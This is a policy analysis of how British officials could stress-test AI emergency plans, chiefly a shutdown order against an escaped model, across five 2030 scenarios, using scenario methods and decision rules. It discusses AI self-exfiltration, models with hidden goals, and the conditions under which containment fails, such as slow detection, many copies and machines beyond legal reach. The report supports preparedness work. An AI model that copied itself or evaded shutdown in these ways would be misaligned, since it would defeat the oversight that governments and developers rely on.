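# Testing government AI contingency plans against multiple plausible futures

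## What is tested, and against what

A contingency plan is officials' advance plan for who will do what in a given emergency, and with which powers and resources. Governments have such plans for floods, epidemics and power failures. Researchers and some legislators now want them for emergencies involving artificial intelligence (AI), above all for loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

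Such a plan depends on circumstances that planners do not control, such as who owns the computers, how far capable AI systems have spread, and whether other states will help. Nobody knows what those circumstances will be in 2030. One response is to describe several contrasting futures and stress-test the plan, which means checking how it performs in each. Foresight practitioners also call this "wind-tunnelling". The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five ready-made futures for such tests.

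### The parts of a plan

A usable plan has a trigger, a lead body, legal powers, a sequence of steps, and resources. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file "if-then" plans, each with a threshold for action, the action itself and the resources committed to it. A government also needs legal authority over somebody else's property, which a company switching off its own product does not, and it has to settle which of several departments gives the order.

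A proposed British law shows how these parts could be written into legislation. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, put forward by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. To use them, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network has suffered a compromise, that an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused or contributed to it, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure channel to the minister and rehearse the shutdown regularly. The minister would report to Parliament within seven days.

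The drafting also shows how easily an assumption slips into a plan. The clause defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model running in secret on rented machines would not meet that definition, so the trigger might never fire for it, even though the same clause lists AI systems that escape human oversight among the dangers on which the minister must report. A court could read the definition more broadly, but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

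The clause was only a proposal. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office rejected calls from peers in the House of Lords for a similar power. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports a spokesperson's argument that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not prevent their misuse elsewhere. Other parts of a plan are unsettled too. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Prime Minister, but a committee that oversees AI policy in general is not the same as a named official with a duty to give the shutdown order at any hour.

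### A plan to shut down an escaped model

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe an emergency that can be used to test such a plan. An unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need. In the simplest plan, once the government learns of the escape, a minister orders the cloud providers to shut down the rented computers running the model.

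The order goes to the cloud providers because the developer can no longer stop the system. US proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act, one of several bills covered in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. Such a requirement is of little use once a copy runs on machines the developer doesn't control.

The plan looks complete, but it works only if four things are true that appear nowhere in its text.

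The government has to be able to identify the providers. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US authorities could not both quickly and lawfully stop a runaway system by cutting its electricity, partly because they might not find the machines. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so an escaped copy could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. Rules with a size threshold can miss these sites. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the UK bill would impose new duties on standalone data centres only from 1 megawatt of computing load upwards, and on centres that a company runs purely for itself only from 10 megawatts.

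The providers also have to be within legal reach. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told MPs that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft account for 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, citing the Competition and Markets Authority (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Two phone calls might therefore reach most of the market, but both companies are American and the machines may be in any country. Mondaq notes that the bill's duties bind foreign operators as long as they deliver the service in the UK. That would seem to leave out a server abroad that an escaped model has rented and that serves no British customer. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government tabled a further clause that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world.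 Even with that power, whether a company abroad obeys within hours depends a good deal on the government of the country where it is based.

A shutdown can work only if there are few copies of the AI. Each further copy may mean another provider and another order, and missing one copy can make the shutdown fail. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point made a similar point to ITPro about kill switches in general, saying that you would have to find all of the AI before you could shut it down.

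Finally, detection has to be fast. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. One incident is weak evidence about detection times, but those agents belonged to a developer who could watch them, and fewer people would probably be watching an escaped copy on a stranger's hardware.

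Copying and detection belong to a single race against time. Let D be the time until someone notices the escape, O the time it takes to issue the order and carry it out, and C the time the model needs to establish itself on other machines. The plan can succeed only if

D + O < C.

If noticing takes two days and acting takes one, the plan stops a model that needs a week to move but not one that needs six hours, regardless of what the law allows. Colgan and colleagues accept the same limit for power cuts, which are unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

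### Worlds, crisis scenarios and forecasts

All four assumptions hold in some futures and fail in others, so the plan needs testing against more than one future. It is tested against worlds and crisis scenarios, two terms that are easy to confuse. A world is one of the contrasting background futures in a foresight set. It describes standing conditions, such as how capable AI has become, who controls it and how well states cooperate. "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is a world. A crisis scenario is a specific emergency, with a trigger and a course of events, that could happen in one or more worlds. The escape to rented cloud computers is a crisis scenario.

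The literature uses "scenario" for both futures and emergencies. The Government Office for Science calls its five futures "scenarios", as do most foresight teams. Its introductory guide, *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, explains that exploratory scenarios "describe plausible future worlds". Mengesha and colleagues use "scenario" for the emergencies and "worlds" for the government's futures. A reader who misses this difference can easily confuse claims about emergencies with claims about futures.

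Neither a world nor a crisis scenario is a forecast, which would attach a probability or a date, such as a 5% chance that a model escapes to rented machines by 2029. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its worlds and expects the real future to mix elements of several. It also leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government. The test requires this, because a plan to create a British shutdown power would automatically pass in a world that already had an effective one.

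### Why not rank the risks?

Most risk management starts from forecasts. Officials estimate how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, and prepare first for the risks with the highest expected harm. Mengesha and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" and argue that it fails for AI, because expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude, new capabilities can appear abruptly, and failures take unexpected forms.

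When experts disagree widely about how likely a risk is, its rank by expected harm depends on whose estimate is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe flood has a yearly chance of 1 in 50 and would do 100 units of harm, so its expected harm is 2 units a year. An escaped AI model would do 10,000 units. One group of experts puts the yearly chance of an escape at 1 in 100, another at 1 in 100,000. The expected harm is then either 100 units a year, fifty times the flood's, or 0.1, a twentieth of it. Averaging the two estimates gives about 50 units, almost all of it from the higher one. Some official methods avoid the problem by excluding certain risks. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

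This condition is called deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the range of outcomes. The Government Office for Science says that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve it. That slightly overstates the problem, since some of the doubt about AI in 2030 will shrink as 2030 approaches, but the plan has to exist before then. Mengesha describes two ways in which planning from forecasts goes wrong. Either the parties cannot agree on the underlying assumptions and do nothing, or they settle on one future and the plan fails when a different one occurs.

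An if-then plan relies on a trigger, so people need only recognise a model's escape when it happens, not predict when it will. The plan still assumes a great deal about the conditions at that moment, and the stress test examines those assumptions.

Leaving probabilities out of a stress test only postpones the judgement about likelihood. Money spent on one plan is unavailable for another, so funding a plan is a kind of bet on which futures are likely. Mengesha and colleagues concede that when every case in a collection counts equally, the mix of cases determines how much weight each kind of case gets. Postponing the judgement is useful, though, because people who disagree about how probable Take-Off is can still agree on whether a shutdown order would work there, and anyone who trusts a forecast can apply weights afterwards.

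### Three questions behind "compatible"

Analysts who ask whether something is compatible with a world may have any of three questions in mind, and each needs different evidence.

Internal consistency concerns only whether the features of the world fit with one another. A future in which hardly anyone uses AI but AI has replaced most office workers is inconsistent, and testing a plan against it would teach nothing. The Government Office for Science removed such combinations before it wrote its five narratives.

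An analyst checks whether a crisis scenario could happen in a given world, without considering any plan. Mengesha and colleagues score each pair of scenario and world 1 if the crisis could occur as narrated, 0.5 if only a weakened version could, and 0 if its premise could not hold in that world. The escape scenario would score 0 in a world where no model can operate for long without human help.

Whether a plan would work in a given world during a given crisis scenario depends on whether the plan's assumptions would hold there. For the shutdown order, someone has to judge whether the providers would be identifiable and within reach, whether there would be few copies, and whether detection would be fast.

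A plan may be most likely to work in the futures where it is least needed. In "Slow Burn", where AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms, a shutdown order would probably work well, but officials would seldom need it. In "Take-Off", it is far more plausible that they would need the order, but it is far less likely to succeed. Recording the order as "compatible" with both futures hides this difference, which is the most important result of the exercise.

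Mengesha and colleagues nearly make this mistake themselves. They find that every crisis in their collection can occur in at least two of the five UK worlds, and infer that the response capabilities those crises call for are "no-regret", meaning worth having whichever world arrives. But the finding shows only that the need could arise in at least two worlds, not that the response would work there or that anyone would want it in the others. They do label the coding illustrative and a first pass.

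### The table to fill in

The results of a stress test go in a table with a row for each plan and a column for each world. Each crisis scenario needs a separate table, because a plan suited to an escaped model may be useless against an AI-assisted biological attack. The table for the escape to rented cloud computers uses the five UK worlds as columns. The other rows come from Colgan and colleagues' ladder of shutdown measures.

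| Plan | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order cloud providers to shut down the rented computers | | | | | |
| Have the developer shut down the model | | | | | |
| Compel network companies to disconnect the site | | | | | |
| Cut the site's electricity | | | | | |

The analyst fills in one column at a time. If the crisis cannot happen in that column's world, the analyst marks the whole column "cannot occur", which does not count as a pass because the plans have not been tested. Otherwise, the analyst goes through each plan's assumptions and enters a judgement with the reason for it.

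One example is testing the shutdown order against Take-Off, a Government Office for Science scenario with severe risks from misaligned systems (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend), a race that pushes safety aside, weak international cooperation and concentrated ownership of AI. The crisis the order is meant to address could clearly happen in this scenario. Concentrated ownership may make the providers easier to identify, but weak cooperation puts machines abroad beyond the order's legal reach, and a system that capable would probably copy itself faster than a ministry can act. A reasonable entry would be "fails: legal reach, speed", with the reasons more useful than the verdict because they tell officials what to repair.

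It also shows whether the other rows offer any protection. Cutting the electricity is a backstop for the shutdown order when a data centre's operator refuses to comply. But Colgan and colleagues note that a power cut, like the order, fails when the system is running on computers outside the country's jurisdiction. In that future, a government with both plans is no better prepared than a government with one.

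## How a national set of AI scenarios is built and checked

The five scenarios in that table are based on an earlier set that British officials built quickly in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the procedure, and the 2026 edition keeps most of its structure.

### From 27 open questions to five worlds

The team worked with more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government departments to list 27 open questions about the future of AI, such as whether open-source models would keep pace with closed ones and whether chip supply chains would stay global. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are important and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who can access it, how safe it is, how widely people and businesses use it, and how far states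 cooperate.

Each of the five uncertainties became an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On the access axis, for example, either big technology companies run centralised models and control who may use them, or start-ups and open-source developers run their own. The team admitted that two outcomes per axis was unrealistically simple, but even this produced 32 combinations, far more than any department would work through.

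The team then compared the outcomes and threw out combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left thirteen. Experts voted on these, and the team chose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. After that, it wrote full narratives and scored each world from 1 to 5 on every axis, which restored some of the detail lost by using extremes.

The vote narrowed the range of futures a plan could be tested against. The eight combinations that lost had passed the consistency check and could still happen, but they seemed less useful. None of the winners scored above 3 on global cooperation, so a plan that relied on foreign help was never tested in a world where such help was easy to get. This was partly deliberate. The team wanted worlds without any new action by the UK, and it excluded largely favourable futures because most of the experts thought that reaching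 one would take government action.

### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty because the old "use" axis had mixed up how widely people use AI with how that use affects jobs. It also moved constraints such as computing power from the "access" axis to the "capability" axis, and renamed the "safety" axis "security".

The 2023 worlds already had scores from 1 to 5, but the new edition defines the ends of each scale as the limits of what the office considers plausible for 2030. A 1 on capability still means AI substantially stronger than today's, a 1 on adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 on security still allows for some malicious use. The ends had to change because AI had already passed one of them. The lowest capability outcome in 2023 was a system limited to "call and response" with human oversight, but by 2026 AI agents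 were completing long tasks with little human help. The same score can therefore mean different things in the two editions.

It is less clear whether the office repeated the elimination. The office says the new worlds use the same methodology, but it does not describe a second round of eliminating combinations or a second vote. A full rerun would have been more work, because six axes with two outcomes each give 64 combinations and 60 pairs of outcomes. Twenty of those pairs involve labour displacement, which had no axis of its own in 2023.

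The office describes revising the earlier scenarios. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, "AI 'Wild West'" became Open Frontier, and "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" absorbed "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and became Take-Off. The office also added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

Thirteen government departments and bodies contributed to workshops, and 16 outside experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, reviewed the work or gave advice. Such reviewers can spot an incoherent scenario, but they are less likely to notice a coherent combination that nobody has written up.

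### The five worlds and their scores

The scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score is favourable for security and cooperation, but for labour displacement it means AI mostly replaces workers.

| World | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
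| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The value for distribution in Slow Burn is uncertain. It is 3 in the narrative's heading and in *AI 2030 Scenarios*, the PDF edition of the 2026 set, but 2 in the office's annex on changes since 2023. The narrative fits 3 better because it describes affordable AI and a narrower gap between open and closed models.

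In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 as developers run short of computing power and good data. Organisations use AI widely but give it little autonomy, and defences against AI-enabled attacks generally keep up.

In the Open Frontier scenario, AI has the same level of capability, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with closed ones. Attackers generally outpace defenders. Operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, some of which have then coordinated vast numbers of copies, gathered resources and evaded shutdown. An emergency like the escape to rented computers therefore doesn't require the highest level of capability.

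In Augmented Growth, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, but people still supervise most of the work. Earlier accidents and misuse have pushed allies to agree on shared safety standards, though the allies struggle to confirm who is complying.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies control equally capable AI. The AI replaces many office workers, unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

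In the Take-Off scenario, a partnership between the US government and its leading AI companies controls the most advanced systems. The leading system has developed hidden goals and already runs critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss such incidents because fixes appear to work and nobody wants to fall behind.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier share a capability score, and so do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. Comparing the scenarios within each pair shows a planner how much a plan's results depend on factors other than AI capability. If the shutdown order works in Slow Burn and fails in Open Frontier, capability doesn't explain the difference. The set is less helpful for separating the other axes. Cooperation scores above 3 only in Augmented Growth, which also has the highest security score, so a success there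 could be due to either. The analyst has to check the plan's assumptions to find out which.

The scenarios also diverge late. Progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, while the leap in Transformation Economy and Take-Off comes from 2029 onwards. A plan written in 2026 may therefore have to work for its first two or three years while any of the five scenarios is still possible.

### Checking the combinations in pairs

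For the 2023 elimination, the office used general morphological analysis, a method for finding which features can exist together. The analyst lists the variables, gives each a few possible states, and checks whether each pair of states from different variables could coexist. If a pair could not, the analyst removes every combination that contains it.

Five axes make 10 pairs (5 × 4 ÷ 2). With two states on each axis, each pair of axes has four pairs of states, so there are 40 pairs of states to judge. An impossible pair of states fixes two axes and leaves the other three free, so ruling it out removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations. Depending on which pairs are impossible, ruling out four can be enough to reduce the 32 combinations to 13.

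An analyst could almost as easily have judged all 32 combinations directly. The method saves more work when each axis has more states. Six axes with five states each allow 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs. Pairs are also easier to debate, because an expert on labour markets can say whether two conditions fit together without having to judge a whole scenario.

A small example uses three of the 2026 axes (capability, adoption and labour displacement), each reduced to low and high, which gives 12 pairs to judge. Suppose the analyst strikes out low adoption with high labour displacement, because AI that few firms use can't replace most workers, and low capability with high labour displacement, because weak AI can't do most people's jobs.

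| Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Survives |
| Low | Low | High | Out, for both reasons |
| Low | High | Low | Survives |
| Low | High | High | Out: AI too weak |
| High | Low | Low | Survives |
| High | Low | High | Out: too few users |
| High | High | Low | Survives |
| High | High | High | Survives |

Five of the eight combinations remain. The fourth row was struck out because its AI is weak, but that reason is open to challenge. Open Frontier has the lowest capability score and still has significant layoffs in some sectors, and a company may well dismiss people before its AI can do all their work. If the fourth row is restored, six combinations remain.

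So the result depends on how strictly the analyst rules out combinations, and it is safer to exclude only those that are impossible than to exclude unlikely ones too. Experts at the 2023 workshops thought that high use fitted best with safe systems, since people and businesses are more likely to use AI that they consider safe. The Take-Off scenario, however, combines a security score of 1 with an adoption score of 4. This is believable because, in the narrative, the leading system hides its aims so well that its users trust it, while an arms race pushes everyone to adopt it. An analyst who had ruled out "unsafe and widely used" as incoherent would have excluded the scenario that matters most to a plan for loss of control.

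Removing a combination merely because it is unusual would bring judgements of likelihood back into a set of scenarios that is supposed to do without them. The 2023 team seems to have avoided this at least once. The Government Office for Science reports that experts thought high capability fitted best with tightly controlled access, yet one of its five chosen scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, had the top score for both capability and open access.

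### When every pair fits but the world does not

Features of a scenario can be compatible in pairs but implausible all together. One example is a world with highly capable AI, open access, poor global cooperation and high security. Capable AI can be secure if safety research keeps up. Open models can be secure because outsiders are able to inspect them. Countries that don't cooperate can still secure their own systems. No pair is impossible, so the combination passes a morphological check. But capable AI, open access and poor cooperation each make security harder to achieve, and nothing in this world offsets them.

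Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, can catch this. ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre that developed the method, recommends such techniques on its *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* web page for topics where people know only qualitatively how things affect one another and the connections are too complex to work through in one's head. Experts, stakeholders or the research literature supply the judgements about these effects.

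The analyst scores how strongly each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). One state can influence another without being influenced in return, so the analyst scores each direction separately. Five variables with two states each need 80 scores, twice as many judgements as the morphological check.

To test a world, the analyst takes one variable at a time and adds up the influences that each of its states receives from the rest of that world:

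support for a state = sum of the influences on it from the states of all the other variables

The world is consistent if, for every variable, the state it actually has gets at least as much support as any alternative. Here is the calculation for security in the example, with invented scores:

| Condition in this world | Effect on high security | Effect on low security |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI | −1 | +1 |
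| Open access | −1 | +1 |
| Poor global cooperation | −2 | +2 |
| Total support | −4 | +4 |

Low security has far more support than high security, so the world as described is inconsistent. The analyst can switch security to low and recalculate the other variables, since insecure AI may reduce adoption. Repeating this leads either to a world that no longer changes or to an endless cycle.

The same arithmetic can keep a combination that a strict pairwise check would discard. Suppose that in Take-Off, high capability adds 2 to the support for high adoption, the arms race adds 1, and poor security subtracts 2. The total is still +1, so high adoption holds despite poor security.

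The Transformation Economy scenario would be a good candidate for this test. The Government Office for Science says that closed models have more safeguards, but also that safety measures tend to lag behind capability and that poor cooperation makes AI less secure. The scenario combines closed models, fast progress and the lowest possible cooperation score with a security score of 4. Whether the test would support that 4 depends on how strong each influence is, but the office gives only their directions.

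A world that fails the test may still belong in the table, because the method looks for conditions that would persist. An emergency can also happen while conditions are changing. For example, a government might need its plan during a few months when AI is secure but the world is uncooperative, just before security breaks down.

*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that cross-impact methods without probabilities are a poor basis for risk assessment, where an estimate may be too high but should never be lower than the real risk. This objection appears to apply to Weimer-Jehle's method, which uses no probabilities. A high consistency score is therefore not a reliable measure of how dangerous or likely a world is, though the objection does not count against using the method to choose worlds.

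### Choices that affect a test

The Government Office for Science leaves UK policy out of its scenarios but includes the policies of other governments. In Take-Off, for instance, China has nationalised its AI sector. Leaving out UK policy is hard in Augmented Growth, where the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on shared safety standards. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so British diplomacy has presumably already played a part. Officials who used this scenario to test a plan for negotiating such standards would be assuming part of the outcome the plan is meant to achieve.

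The office declines to give likelihoods for its scenarios, but some of its general findings nearly amount to likelihoods. It expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, while in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete. A busy official could easily conclude that Open Frontier is improbable and skip it. That would be a bad omission when testing the shutdown order, because copies of capable models are hardest to count in that scenario.

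One world can also turn into another, and the narratives suggest some ways this could happen. If AI research became fully automated in Transformation Economy, systems that vastly outperform experts could appear suddenly, which would bring that world close to Take-Off. Slow Burn might end with a breakthrough that catches institutions unprepared. Testing a plan against five snapshots of 2030 will not show whether it keeps working during such a change.

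A future that combines features of several scenarios may be harder for a plan to handle than any one of them. In Open Frontier there are probably too many copies for the shutdown order to work, and in Take-Off there is probably too little time. No scenario in the 2026 set has both problems in full, because the only one with top capability scores just 2 on distribution. Unpredictable Advanced AI had both in 2023, but it was merged into Take-Off, where the leading developers no longer release open models. A department that wants to test its plan against very powerful, widely distributed AI now has to write that scenario itself.

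The office generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, because more reliable AI has more uses and people trust it more. Adoption therefore scores 1 or 3 in the worlds where capability is lowest, and 4 or 5 in all the others. The office concedes that adoption could lag behind capability, for example if access is heavily restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers hold back use. Labour displacement could then be lower as well.

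The assumption leaves out futures where very capable AI exists but few organisations use it. These futures are coherent, and the fifth row of the small example above is one. The 2023 set also included one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 on capability and only 2 on use.

These futures matter for emergency planning because a developer might keep its strongest system for its own research. If that system escaped, the trigger in Sobel's proposed clause might not fire, as with any unreleased model. Shutting the system down would do the public very little harm, since hardly anyone outside the company would have used it. In Transformation Economy, where AI is built into payment systems, a broad shutdown could do serious harm. A stress test that leaves out a world of high capability and low adoption will tend to overstate the harm from a shutdown and miss cases where the government has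 no legal trigger.

The annex lists further assumptions for the scenarios with more adoption and displacement: computing capacity keeps growing exponentially, AI becomes much cheaper than a human worker, and the UK keeps its access to AI models. The office mentions that the United States might restrict access after 2030. But there is no separate scenario for a crisis in which a foreign government or supplier suddenly cuts Britain off, so planners have to add it as a shock.

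### Instructions to departments

The Government Office for Science wants departments to use the scenarios as a common baseline. For each scenario, officials should ask how they would meet their department's objectives, where their plan would fail, and what they could measure to tell whether the scenario was approaching. They should also consider which features of the scenario the UK can influence, and whether their proposal makes the scenario more likely.

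The office recommends three kinds of exercise. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In a stress test, they note which features of each scenario help or hinder a policy, who gains and who loses, and what they would have to start, stop or change today. In the third exercise, they look for actions that appear in more than one scenario, since these may deserve priority.

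The third exercise adds a sudden shock, such as the failure of a policy that officials trust, a break in a trend, or an event nobody expected. In one of the office's examples, a system of safety checks fails because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose AI across all its uses. The Government Office for Science had offered ready-made shocks in its 2023 set, including a security breach that gives the public unrestricted access to a leading company's models. Officials can use such a shock as the crisis scenario when they stress-test a contingency plan.

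The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the set, and its experience shows how easily a department can narrow the range of futures it tests against. It assumed AI would be highly capable and asked how the health and care system would deploy AI, govern it and capture its value. It therefore kept only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

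That may be sensible for long-term health policy, but it would leave an emergency planner with significant gaps. None of the three remaining worlds scores above 3 on distribution. Open Frontier is gone, along with the world where rogue systems evade shutdown even though AI progress has slowed. A shutdown order could pass in all three worlds without being tested against one in which many countries and companies run models close to the frontier.

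The office asks departments to identify robust policies and refine weaker ones, but sets no threshold for robustness. Each department must decide whether a plan that works in four scenarios and fails disastrously in the fifth is robust.

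## Rules for calling a plan robust

Decision theory offers several rules for judging whether success in four worlds makes up for failure in the fifth. The rules can rank the same two plans in opposite orders, so a department that calls a plan robust should say which rule it used.

In an invented example, a government is preparing for an AI model to escape to rented cloud computers, and it can afford to prepare only one of two plans. One is a shutdown order to the cloud providers. The other is to run essential services manually, with hospitals, water companies and banks disconnecting their AI systems and relying on people, paper and older equipment. Each plan gets a score from 0 to 10 in each world for how well it would protect the public if the escape happens. The minimum standard is 5, which means that essential services keep running at a basic level.

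| Plan | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order | 10 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Manual services | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The shutdown order needs identifiable providers, legal reach, few copies and fast detection. All four conditions hold in Slow Burn, because a weak model copies itself slowly and good defences detect it early. In Augmented Growth, allied governments help to reach machines abroad but can't always confirm that a provider has complied, so the order loses a point. In Transformation Economy, there are few places to search because two companies control the AI. Its score of 9 in that scenario depends on both American companies obeying a British order and on the order not disrupting payment systems. Those assumptions are generous, but lowering the score to 4 would not change which plan wins under any of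 the rules below. In Open Frontier, the order misses too many copies, and in Take-Off it is too slow and lacks sufficient legal reach.

The manual plan doesn't require anyone to find the model, so its scores vary little. The scores are never high because the plan leaves the model running. The plan can work only if enough people still know how to do the work and the services can run without AI. People have kept those skills in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, but manual work is slow, so the plan scores 5 in both. It scores 6 in Open Frontier, on the assumption that frequent attacks have given staff some practice. In Transformation Economy many office workers have lost their jobs, and the plan scores 5 on the assumption that services can call some of them back. In Take-Off AI has replaced most workers and the leading system already runs critical systems, so the plan falls just short.

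### Four rules and what they assume

In the formulas, f(x, s) is the score of plan x in world s, and n is the number of worlds.

The simplest rule counts the worlds in which a plan meets the minimum standard, T:

share(x) = (number of worlds in which f(x, s) ≥ T) ÷ n

This rule chooses the plan that meets the standard in the largest share of scenarios. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018), which compares eleven rules from water planning and other fields, calls it Starr's domain criterion and traces it to Starr (1963). Strictly, the criterion measures how much of the whole range of possible futures a plan meets the standard in, and analysts often approximate this with the share of scenarios. The manual plan passes in four worlds of five (80%) and the shutdown order in three (60%), so the manual plan ranks higher.

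This rule assumes that officials can agree on a standard and that only passing or failing matters, so a score of 4 counts the same as a 0. The result can also depend heavily on where officials set the standard. Three of the manual plan's four passing scores are exactly 5, so raising the standard to 6 would drop the plan's share to 20% and the shutdown order would win.

The statistician Abraham Wald (1950) proposed judging each plan by its worst result:

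worst case(x) = the smallest f(x, s) in any world

The maximin rule picks the plan with the highest worst-case score, which here is the manual plan, by 4 to 2. The rule needs no probabilities, and analysts only have to rank the outcomes. But it ignores how a plan scores outside its worst world, so a plan that scored 4 in every world would tie with one that scored 4 in Take-Off and 10 in the others.

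Leonard Savage (1951) compared each plan with the best available alternative. The regret of a plan in a world is how much worse it does there than the best plan would have done:

regret(x, s) = (the best score of any plan in world s) − f(x, s)

The plan with the smallest maximum regret wins. The shutdown order has regrets of 0, 3, 0, 0 and 2, and the manual plan has regrets of 5, 0, 4, 4 and 0. Their maximum regrets are 3 and 5, so the shutdown order wins.

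Regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose a new proposal would cut all the country's international data connections, and it scores 9 in Take-Off but only 1 everywhere else because it does so much damage. The shutdown order's regret in Take-Off rises from 2 to 7, while the manual plan's largest regret stays at 5. The manual plan now wins, although neither of the old plans has changed and nobody would choose the new one, whose largest regret is 9. Officials who use this rule should therefore be wary of extreme options added to the list.

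The weighted average multiplies each score by the weight of its world and adds up the results:

average(x) = w₁f(x, s₁) + w₂f(x, s₂) + … + wₙf(x, sₙ), where the weights add up to 1

This rule picks the plan with the highest weighted average. Using equal weights follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats worlds as equally likely when there are no grounds for thinking one likelier than another. The shutdown order averages 6.6 and the manual plan 5.0.

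Averaging a plan's scores lets success in one world compensate for failure in another. That makes sense when a government faces many similar gambles and can expect good and bad results to balance out. It makes less sense for a single catastrophe, because people living through Take-Off gain nothing from the plan's score of 10 in Slow Burn.

| Plan | Share of worlds passed | Worst case | Largest regret | Equal-weight average |
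|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order | 60% | 2 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Manual services | 80% | 4 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Winner | Manual services | Manual services | Shutdown order | Shutdown order |

The average and regret rules also assume that the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful. Suppose a second group of experts ranks all the outcomes in the same order as the first, but considers failure worse and near-perfect success less valuable. They score the shutdown order 8, 1, 7, 7 and 0, and keep the manual plan's scores the same. The manual plan now has the higher average, 5.0 to 4.6, and its largest regret is 3, compared with 5 for the shutdown order. Two of the four verdicts flip even though both groups rank the outcomes identically. Panels that can only sort outcomes into "good", "fair" and "bad" should be cautious about averaging them.

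### Why the rules disagree

McPhail and colleagues break every rule down into three choices: which number to use for each world (the raw score, the regret, or a pass or fail), which worlds to include, and how to combine the results. For example, the worst-case rule uses the raw score from one world, while the equal-weight average uses the raw scores from all of them. Two rules are more likely to agree if they make similar choices, or if one plan beats the other fairly consistently across the worlds. If a plan does at least as well as its rival in every world, it can't rank lower under any of the four rules, so it makes sense to remove plans that are never better than some other plan before debating which rule to use.

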